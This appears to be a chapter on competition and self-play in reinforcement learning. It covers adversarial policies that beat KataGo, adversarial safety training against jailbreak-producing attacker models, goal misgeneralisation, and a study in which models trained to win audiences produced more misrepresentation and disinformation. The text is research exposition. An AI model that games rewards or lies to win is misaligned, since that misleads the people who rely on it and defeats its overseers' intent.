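Winning can be too rare a signal to learn from, even against a well-matched opponent. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions in a game, and an agent that was rewarded only for the final result learnt nothing.

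The solution was to give each agent an internal reward for each of 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The learning algorithm adjusted the agent's policy to increase these internal rewards. A slower evolutionary process adjusted the rewards so that agents that learnt from them would win more often. This process used a population of 30 agents that played with and against one another. From time to time it compared two agents, and the losing one could copy the better one's policy and internal rewards, with occasional random changes of 20 percent.

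Early in training, agents received a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents defended their own base more towards the end of training, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

Pairs of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players. The agents reacted faster and tagged more accurately, hitting on 80 percent of attempts compared with 48 percent for humans, but they still won more often than humans when the experimenters reduced their accuracy to a human level. Agents trained through self-play, with the game's standard points as rewards, stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players. This comparison does not isolate the effect of evolving the rewards, because the better agents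 also trained in a population and had a different network.

The method separates the designer's aim, which is winning, from the reward that trains the policy. An agent can therefore earn a high reward without achieving the aim, as the boat in Coast Runners did. If tagging brings more internal reward per minute than capturing flags, an agent may learn to tag and never capture a flag. Evolution removes such rewards because agents that learn from them lose matches. But it selects only on the results of the games it runs. An agent could learn to value tagging for its own sake, and those results would not reveal this as long as tagging helped its team win.

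Two professional games testers also looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, they won consistently after six hours of practice by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed in every game, as it had in training, they won only 25 percent of games even after 12 hours. The agents were therefore skilled, but their advantage depended on opponents not having time to study a particular map.

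### What winning leaves out

An agent rewarded for winning can earn the same reward by playing better or by making its opponent play worse. Suppose two agents each have 10 points, and one of them can either gain 2 or make its rival lose 3. If its reward is the difference in points, it prefers to harm the rival, because that puts it 3 ahead instead of 2. The total then falls from 20 to 17. If its reward depends only on who wins, the two options are equally good. This matters much more in a market than in a board game, where points have no value outside the game. A reward for outselling a rival also does not depend on whether the sales pitch was true, a problem discussed in a later section.

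A reward for winning also doesn't restrict how an agent may win, so the designers have to add any limits themselves. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the limits placed on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Earlier StarCraft programs had relied on tens of thousands of actions per minute or on seeing the whole map at once. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in five seconds and saw the game through a movable camera, as a human does.

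Agents can also keep weaknesses in situations that rarely arise in training. Suppose a certain kind of position occurs in one of every 100,000 self-play games, and the agent loses from it when it should win. Correcting the mistake would change one result from −1 to 1, which raises the average reward by only 0.00002, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent that can bring about this position in every game will win every game.

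### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

An adversarial policy is trained to make one particular opponent fail. Adam Gleave and colleagues studied such policies in 2020 against simulated humanoid robots that had learnt a zero-sum game through self-play. The robots performed below human level, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its parameters. The adversary learnt only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. As its win rate rose, it faced stronger versions of KataGo.

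The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

A second adversary, trained against the protected version, gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts with more than 99 percent confidence that it will win until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. The table shows how often this adversary beat the original KataGo for different numbers of search steps KataGo took before each move.

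| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 search steps. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so searching further is not a practical defence.

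The adversary plays Go badly. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Winning against KataGo therefore did not require general skill at Go, and KataGo's own general skill did not protect it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learnt the method from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

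In principle, self-play could produce a policy without such weaknesses. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and a player that follows its part of the equilibrium is guaranteed at least a fixed average result, whatever its opponent does. KataGo's training evidently did not come close to an equilibrium, even though its ordinary play was superhuman.

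### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The resulting networks reliably beat the original adversary. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) trained new adversaries against later versions and found that those versions were still vulnerable.

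They tried two other defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows results from new adversaries trained against each defended program.

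| Defence | Type of attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Inducing a needless sacrifice | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's adversary | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separate adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
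| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary almost always lost when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, whereas the original adversary had beaten the undefended program with the same amount of search. Defending against an attack that no longer changes also took relatively little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

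KataGo failed to learn the general idea behind the attack. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People find all these variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo could beat one and lose to the next. A lack of examples does not explain the failure, because 18 percent of KataGo's training games in each of the nine rounds were against an adversary.

The vision transformer result makes the original network design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strengths and way of evaluating positions gives an agent little reason to explore. They have not established this, since they did not train a Go program without self-play for comparison. They recommend trying training against a more varied population of opponents. Their tests end with the May 2024 network, so they do not show how well later versions of KataGo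 defend themselves.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent fails without first training an opponent. This could reduce the effort of finding attacks, which was the bottleneck in the nine rounds.

### Cycles and the AlphaStar league

Self-play can also fail by cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays rock meets its own copy and learns to play paper. The next version learns scissors to beat paper, and the one after that returns to rock. Every version beats the one before it, so the training records show constant success even though the agent makes no progress. The cycle occurs because an agent that fully adapts to its latest opponent forgets how to beat earlier ones. The spiral in matching pennies, where two players move at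 the same time, has a different cause.

Fictitious self-play addresses this by training the agent against a mixture of all its past versions. If the past versions played rock once and paper once, paper earns an average of 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the agent stays with paper. It switches to scissors only when paper is common enough among its past versions. Over time, the mixture approaches the equilibrium of one third each.

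Training against an equal mixture of past versions gives little weight to rare but effective strategies. If an agent beats 99 past versions and always loses to one, its average win rate is 99 percent, and it learns little from most of its games. AlphaStar's training therefore chose opponents according to how often the agent beat them. One rule gives an opponent that the agent beats with probability x a weight of (1 − x)^k, where a larger k favours hard opponents more strongly. Another uses x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. The table shows the share of games against each of four past opponents, with k = 2.

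| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal mixture | Hardest first | Similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 76% | 21% |

Vinyals and colleagues combined these rules in a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents trained to beat everyone, playing 35 percent of their games in self-play and most of the rest against past members of the league, where they faced the hardest opponents most often. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. League exploiters looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players, and the researchers periodically reset many of them to an early network that had learnt from human games, so that they would look for different weaknesses.

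All three kinds of agent received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Their roles differed because they faced different opponents. A main exploiter earns a high reward for a strategy that beats the main agents, even if that strategy would fail against most other players. The reward therefore encourages it to find the sort of weakness that the Go adversaries found, while the main agents are still learning and can correct it.

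The league had 12 learning agents, which trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 fixed players. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players. The main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses to exploit. In a smaller comparison, agents trained by plain self-play also reached high ratings but forgot more of what they had learnt.

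The main agents received rewards for following building plans taken from human games as well as for winning, and training penalised agents for moving too far from human play. Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human games critical. Without it, an agent that had learnt to fight with ground units would lose more games when it first tried aircraft, and would give them up before learning to use them well.

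The human opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against opponents who repeatedly tried to exploit it. Training a new adversary against the finished program, as in the KataGo studies, would be a stricter test of the league.

### Rewarding an adversary for the right kind of failure

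An adversary in Go has to follow the same rules as its opponent, but one that designs the whole environment has more power, and rewarding it for making the learner fail can give it the wrong incentive. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studied this with agents that learn to find their way through mazes. If the adversary's reward is the negative of the learner's score, the adversary can wall off the goal, so the learner fails every time and learns nothing.

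Their method, PAIRED, adds a reference agent that tries the same mazes. The adversary's reward is the gap between the two scores:

reward = reference agent's score − learner's score.

Suppose the adversary can choose among three mazes.

| Maze | Learner's score | Reference agent's score | Adversary's reward for failure | Adversary's reward for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
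| Hard but solvable | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded for the learner's failure chooses the impossible maze, while one rewarded for the gap in scores chooses the hard but solvable maze, where the learner can improve with practice. Once the learner also scores 0.8 there, the gap is zero and the adversary has to look for another maze. The difficulty therefore rises with the learner's ability, and no designer has to decide what is hard.

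The gap is an estimate of regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the score the learner gets. The learner trains to reduce the gap, while the adversary and the reference agent train to increase it. Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret solves every solvable maze, provided that some policy can do so and that successes are clearly separated from failures.

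Suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1 and failures between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a regret of at most 0.2, because it can lose only the difference between two successes or between two failures. A policy that fails in even one solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in that maze. Minimising the largest regret therefore rules out the second policy. Maximising the lowest score might not rule it out, because every policy fails in an impossible maze, so all policies have almost the same lowest score.

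The proof describes the policy that training should ideally reach, but the three learning agents may not reach it. The estimate also depends on the reference agent. If a maze is solvable but neither agent has learnt to solve it, the gap is zero, just as in an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no reward for choosing it. If both agents always have the same ability, every gap is zero and the adversary gets no guidance.

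In practice, both agents try each maze several times, and the adversary's reward is the reference agent's best score minus the learner's average. This helps training continue even when the agents are equally good. If both solve a maze half the time and each makes four attempts, the reference agent succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94, so the expected gap is 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. The adversary is therefore rewarded for a maze that the learner can solve but has not mastered, and still gets nothing for an impossible one.

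Dennis and colleagues report that PAIRED agents learnt more complex behaviour, and did better in unfamiliar mazes, than agents trained on random mazes or on mazes built by an adversary rewarded for the agent's failure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes an extension called MAESTRO, which chooses the environment and the opponent together. This matters in games where an opponent may be easy to beat in one environment and hard to beat in another.

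### Self-play for language models

Language models can also train by playing games against themselves. *SPIRAL* (2025) does this with two-player zero-sum text games. Its final aim is to improve reasoning in general, not to win the games.

Since one model plays both sides, the algorithm has to correct for any advantage that comes from the role. Suppose equally skilled players win 70 percent of games when they move first. The average reward is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. Without a correction, the algorithm would tend to reinforce whatever the first player did. *SPIRAL* subtracts the role's average reward from each reward. A win then counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first player and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for the second, so the model gets more credit for winning from the weaker position. This made training more stable.

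*SPIRAL* reports that reasoning skills from the games carried over to other tasks in several families of models. This is a more useful result than a high win rate, which could come from tricks that work only against copies of the same model. But the result concerns only reasoning ability, so it does not show whether a model has become more inclined to treat other situations as contests.

A model can also write its own exercises, with one copy (the proposer) writing problems and another (the solver) attempting them. A proposer rewarded whenever the solver fails has the same incentive as the adversary that walls off the goal, and may write problems with no answer. One remedy is to give the proposer a reward of x(1 − x), where x is the solver's success rate. The proposer then earns 0.25 if the solver gets four of eight attempts right, and nothing if the solver gets none or all of them right.

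The proposer can exploit this reward by asking yes-or-no questions that nobody could answer. A solver that guesses will succeed about half the time, which earns the proposer the highest reward. PAIRED's formula has the same weakness when it uses the best of several attempts, because a reference agent that guesses will probably be right at least once. The designer therefore needs a separate check that each problem has a correct answer, such as a program that tests the solution. Another option is to make the proposer complete each task itself to show that it can be done. Dennis and colleagues cite an earlier method that does this, asymmetric self-play, in which one agent looks for the simplest task that it can complete and the learner cannot.

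### Attackers and defenders in safety training

Developers also use competition to make language models refuse harmful requests. Ordinary safety training uses a fixed set of attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A model may learn to resist these prompts but remain vulnerable to others, as KataGo did with the ring attacks. In adversarial training, an attacker keeps producing new prompts while a defender learns to resist them.

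The attacker can have a simple reward for getting a harmful answer. If the defender's reward were the exact opposite, a defender that refused every request, including harmless ones, would never lose. The defender's reward therefore has to include giving useful answers to harmless requests, so the game is no longer purely zero-sum.

The developer also has to decide whether the attacker and defender should be the same model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. This takes about as much computation as ordinary safety training. The paper also argues that a model trained this way can find and correct its own blind spots without adapting too closely to an outside attacker's habits. The KataGo results suggest a risk, because an attacker that shares the defender's blind spots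 may never find them.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) presents AdvGame, which trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other. It compares the result with Self-RedTeam and the original model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower numbers are better. Two attack methods write readable prompts without access to the model's parameters, and a third uses the parameters. The last column shows results for AdvGame's own attacker.

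| Defender | Readable prompts, method 1 | Readable prompts, method 2 | Method that uses the parameters | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

AdvGame's defender was much harder to attack with readable prompts, the main target of its training, but Self-RedTeam did slightly better against the method that uses the parameters. AdvGame's defender had an advantage in the last column because it had trained with that attacker. The two systems differ in more than the number of models, so the comparison does not show that a separate attacker caused the improvement.

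These attacks adapt to the model under test, so they test it better than a fixed list of prompts does. The KataGo studies went further by training a new adversary against each finished defence, and the defences failed against these new adversaries. The equivalent test for a language model would be to freeze the defender, train a new attacker against it with substantial computation, and check separately that the defender still answers harmless requests.

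## Testing a learned goal by changing an agent's partners

Training an adversary against a finished program can reveal its weaknesses, but a partner that isn't hostile can also reveal what training left hidden. An agent's partners are part of its training situation, like the coin in CoinRun, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. If the partners always behaved the same way, a good training score may not show what the agent learnt to pursue.

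### Following a partner that is wrong

Shah and colleagues found an example in an agent that the Cultural General Intelligence Team had built to learn from others. The agent moves through a simulated landscape of obstacles and coloured spheres, and has to visit the spheres in an order that changes each episode. According to the team's original study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the agent gets a reward of 1 for the first sphere and for each correct sphere after that, and a reward of -1 for each wrong one. Nobody tells the agent the order. The order is a cycle that the agent may follow in either direction, so with five spheres a random order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

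During training, a scripted expert that knows the order is often present. The agent earns nothing for staying near the expert, but following it is an easy way to find the right spheres. The expert sometimes disappears, so the agent learns to remember the route and continue alone. In 1,000 test trials, the agent went round in the same direction as the expert in every cycle it completed, although the opposite direction would have earned just as much.

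Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following, and over 100 trials with five spheres it did far worse than a random policy, which usually scores 0 or 1. Following the anti-expert to ten spheres earns 1 for the first and loses 9 on the rest, for a total of −8, while ten correct visits would earn 10. The agent receives its past rewards as an observation, so it had the information to notice the mistake and look for the right order itself.

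The written reward is strongly negative here, so it correctly penalises the behaviour, and the failure is goal misgeneralisation rather than a wrong reward. The agent was also still competent, since it found its way past the obstacles. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck. In training, the partner was never wrong, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" had led to the same behaviour.

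In another trial, the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. This is consistent with a goal of reproducing the route the partner showed, but not with a goal of staying close to the partner.

Although the reward was correct, other parts of the training favoured following. The team measured how much the agent gained from the expert with the score

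CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's own score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, present for the first half only, and absent. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0, one that only follows gets about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers gets about 1. Whenever this score was high, the training program widened the range of tasks, which kept the expert useful.

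In a simpler run, with small, flat worlds and no such adjustment, the score rose to 0.75, approached 1, and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's reward kept rising. The score fell because the agent had learnt to work out the order by trial and error. The same reward can therefore produce agents that differ in whether they depend on the expert.

An agent trained beside an expert does not always learn to follow it. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), new agents did about equally well whether or not they could see an expert, and their CT scores were within the margin of error of 0. For agents that do learn to follow, Shah and colleagues repeat the original team's suggestion to train with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns when a partner is worth copying.

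### The lever game

An agent with the right goal can still fail with a new partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers look the same and have a payoff of 1, while the tenth has a payoff of 0.9.

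A pair trained through self-play settles on one of the nine levers and earns 1 every time. Another pair, trained separately, may settle on a different one. If the two pairs swap partners, the new partners choose the same lever with probability 1/9, so their expected reward is 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that strangers can single out.

Other-Play changes self-play so that agents find this solution. It trains an agent with a copy of itself but shuffles the labels of the nine identical levers separately for each player, so that they cannot agree on "the third lever". If the policy chooses one of these nine levers with total probability q, its expected reward is

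q²/9 + 0.9(1 − q)².

This is 0.11 at q = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at q = 0. Learners could still miss this solution, as in the stag hunt. Choosing the tenth lever is better only if the partner chooses it with probability above 1/9.1, about 11 percent, and a player that picks at random chooses it only 10 percent of the time. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the Other-Play agents did learn to choose it.

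The self-play agents' failure in this game is not goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues use that term only when the agent can achieve the intended goal in the new situation, and nobody can know which of nine identical levers a stranger will choose. Repeating the game with the same partner would be a better test of what the agent has learned to pursue. If the partner chooses the seventh lever every time, and the agent can see this but keeps choosing the third, "pull the third lever" describes its goal better than "match the partner".

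### Private conventions in Hanabi

Agents can develop much more complicated conventions in Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about the colour or rank of their cards and try to play them in the right order, for up to 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the first card from the left. This works well only if the partner knows the code and doesn't take the hint literally.

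Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying their networks and random starting points. They then paired agents trained with the same method. The table shows average scores.

| Training method | Playing with itself | Playing with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
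| Other-Play with the prediction task | 24.1 | 22.1 |

In the prediction task, agents predict whether a card is ready to play or discard. Agents trained with all four methods scored nearly the same with familiar partners, so this score does not show which agents can work with a stranger. Other-Play did not eliminate private codes, because it shuffled only the colours. One agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

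Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost 45 percent of games through mistakes with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 21 points with other agents that differed from it only in their random initialization. An agent that scores well with separately trained agents of its own kind may therefore still score poorly with people.

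Conventions can also depend on earlier rewards. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play agents usually hint at a card's rank to tell their partner to play it. To get an agent that hinted at colours instead, the researchers gave it a bonus of 0.25 for each colour hint, then removed the bonus and trained it for another 24 hours. The bonus was meant to select a convention that would continue without it, though the results varied between runs. Both kinds of agent finish training on the same reward, so the difference in their hints cannot be due to their final reward.

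### Human partners in Overcooked

Micah Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem in 2019 in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained agents in five Overcooked kitchens and then paired them with people. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, did better with people.

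In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum expected reward against any opponent, but team games offer no such guarantee with a new partner. For example, a robot that has learnt to push a crate left gets no reward if its new partner pushes right.

Later methods reduce the need for human data by training agents with more varied partners. Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent with many self-play agents and earlier versions of them. The Cultural General Intelligence Team notes that the resulting agents played well with people, but in the same kitchens they had trained in.

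*OvercookedV2* (Gessler and colleagues, 2025) questions how well the original kitchens test coordination. When training included more of the situations an unfamiliar partner might create, separately trained agents coordinated successfully. The earlier failures may therefore have come mostly from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. If so, they are more like the failure of the agent that got stuck when its view was upside down than that of the agent that followed the anti-expert.

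### Unfamiliar populations

In mixed-motive games, an agent also has to recognise when a partner will exploit it. Du and colleagues say that agents should resist such partners but cooperate with those that reciprocate. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, measures how well agents do this. The agents under test, called the focal population, join a background population that they did not meet in training. The focal agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others, and their score is their average reward. The researchers found that standard learning algorithms had weaknesses that training scores did not reveal.

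The prisoner's dilemma shows why the choice of background population matters. The table gives the focal agent's average reward per round in a long game.

| Focal agent | Partner is a copy of itself | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move | 3 | 3 | 1 |

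An agent that always defects scores highest with partners that always cooperate, and at least as high as the other agents with partners that always defect. Its low score with copies of itself is the only sign in these results that it does not cooperate. A high average reward with unfamiliar partners can therefore come from exploiting them, so testers also need to check how the background population fares.

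The Concordia contest, held in 2024 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applied this kind of test to language-model agents. In Concordia, agents describe their actions in ordinary language, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Contestants built agents around existing language models, and the organisers tested these agents in situations such as negotiations and collective action problems. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation in new situations, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The agents got their goals from text, so the contest measured how well they could cooperate, not what training on such games would teach them to pursue.

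### A known final round

An agent that cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may value its partner's reward, or it may only want to avoid retaliation. A round that the agent knows is the last can show which, because the partner can't retaliate afterward.

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, and the partner is a fixed program that cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. Cooperating throughout earns the agent 10 × 3 = 30. Defecting only in the last round earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, and defecting in the last two earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. A selfish agent that understands the game therefore cooperates nine times and then defects. An agent that values its partner's reward at w times its own still cooperates in the last round if w is above 2/3, the usual threshold when the partner cooperates.

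Varying the stakes gives a better estimate of w. If exploiting a cooperator in the final round pays T instead of 5, the agent cooperates when 3 + 3w > T, which means

w > (T − 3)/3.

An agent that cooperates at T = 4 but defects at T = 5 has a weight between 1/3 and 2/3.

This test works only if the partner is a fixed program. Two selfish players who know each other's motives both expect defection in round ten, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Early defection would then show that the agent expects its partner to defect, and the informative case would never occur.

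Cooperation in the final round is also weaker evidence of altruism than it seems. An agent trained on games with no fixed end may cooperate because it does not understand that the last round is different. An agent that has only learnt to copy its partner will also cooperate if its partner does, so testers need a partner that always defects to tell it apart from a strong altruist.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, observed how 540 language-model agents behaved at the end of a game. Groups of four decided how much to take from a shared stock in each of eight periods. In one condition, where the prompt described payoffs that had no consequences, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 17.7 units more in the final period than their mid-game average, and those based on Llama 4 Maverick took 9.2 more. In another condition, each agent had a reserve and had to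 leave the game if the reserve ran out. The increases were smaller, at 6.0 units for Claude and 0.6 for Llama, and the Llama increase could be due to chance.

It is doubtful that the larger increases reveal selfishness that agents had held back until the end. The program granted every request in full, so no agent could affect another's outcome, and Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the game contained no real dilemma. The agents may have been responding to the story in the prompt. Their stated strategies also did not include the final-period behaviour. When Downes and colleagues asked them afterwards how much they would take for each amount taken by others, none of the 540 agents chose to take the maximum throughout.

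### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of 0 for every outcome fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another.

Shah and colleagues describe a program that learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice. In both choices it observes, she takes the only non-stop flight, which leaves at night. Weights of −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night fit her choices. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit them equally well but imply that she likes expensive night flights, so a program that adopts them will book the wrong flights for her.

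When there are several agents, the others' behavior can also make an agent's reward impossible to identify. Suppose two hunters in the stag hunt always hunt hare. An observer cannot tell whether a stag is worth 4, 100 or nothing to them, because neither can catch one alone. Freihaut and Ramponi's *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows more generally that observing a single Nash equilibrium may not be enough to recover important properties of a game.

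An observer can also miss any part of a reward that depends only on the other agents' actions. Like the second term of a difference reward, that part does not affect an agent's best replies. For example, an agent that receives an extra 100 whenever its partner cooperates plays a single round as it would without the extra reward. In a repeated game, the extra reward can change the agent's behaviour because the agent can influence what its partner does later.

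Occasional mistakes can help an observer, provided that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A common model gives the probability of cooperating as

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the agent values the result of cooperating than that of defecting, and β measures how reliably it chooses the better option. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent with altruism weight w has d = 3w − 2 with a cooperator and d = 4w − 1 with a defector.

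| Agent | Cooperates with a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and unreliable (w = 0, β = 0.25) | 38% | 44% |
| Partly altruistic and more reliable (w = 0.5, β = 1) | 38% | 73% |

An observer who sees these agents only with cooperators cannot tell them apart. An observer who also sees them with defectors can work out both w and β, if the model is correct and the observer knows what each agent expects its partner to do.

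The model may also be wrong. Suppose an agent cooperates 80 percent of the time with cooperators and 20 percent with defectors. To explain this behaviour, w would have to be above 2/3 with cooperators and below 1/4 with defectors, so no single altruism weight fits. Either a penalty for having more than the partner or a habit of copying the partner could explain it. More observations of the same two situations would make the percentages more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

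## What language models learn from competition

A language model that lies to outsell a rival may have learnt to do so in training, or it may be following an instruction to sell as much as possible. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that changes the training and keeps the prompt the same. Few such experiments exist for competition, and the most striking examples come from already trained models that were given a goal in the prompt.

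### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task drew its facts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles, with 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing.

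In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for the same product. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different biographies, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. The customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check claims against the product description. The model's prompt included an instruction to be truthful, but the training signal depended only on which pitch won.

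El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing pitch and makes the winning one more likely, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict the customers' comments, which may show what they liked. It minimises

−log π(winning pitch | product) − λ Σ log π(comment | product, both pitches),

where the sum runs over the 20 customers and λ = 1. The competing pitches come from the same model, as in self-play, but the model trains on a single batch of results, so no opponent adapts to it.

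After training, GPT-4o compared each message with the original facts and flagged false or harmful content. The win rates in the table show how often the audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one. The other rows show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
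|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
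| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
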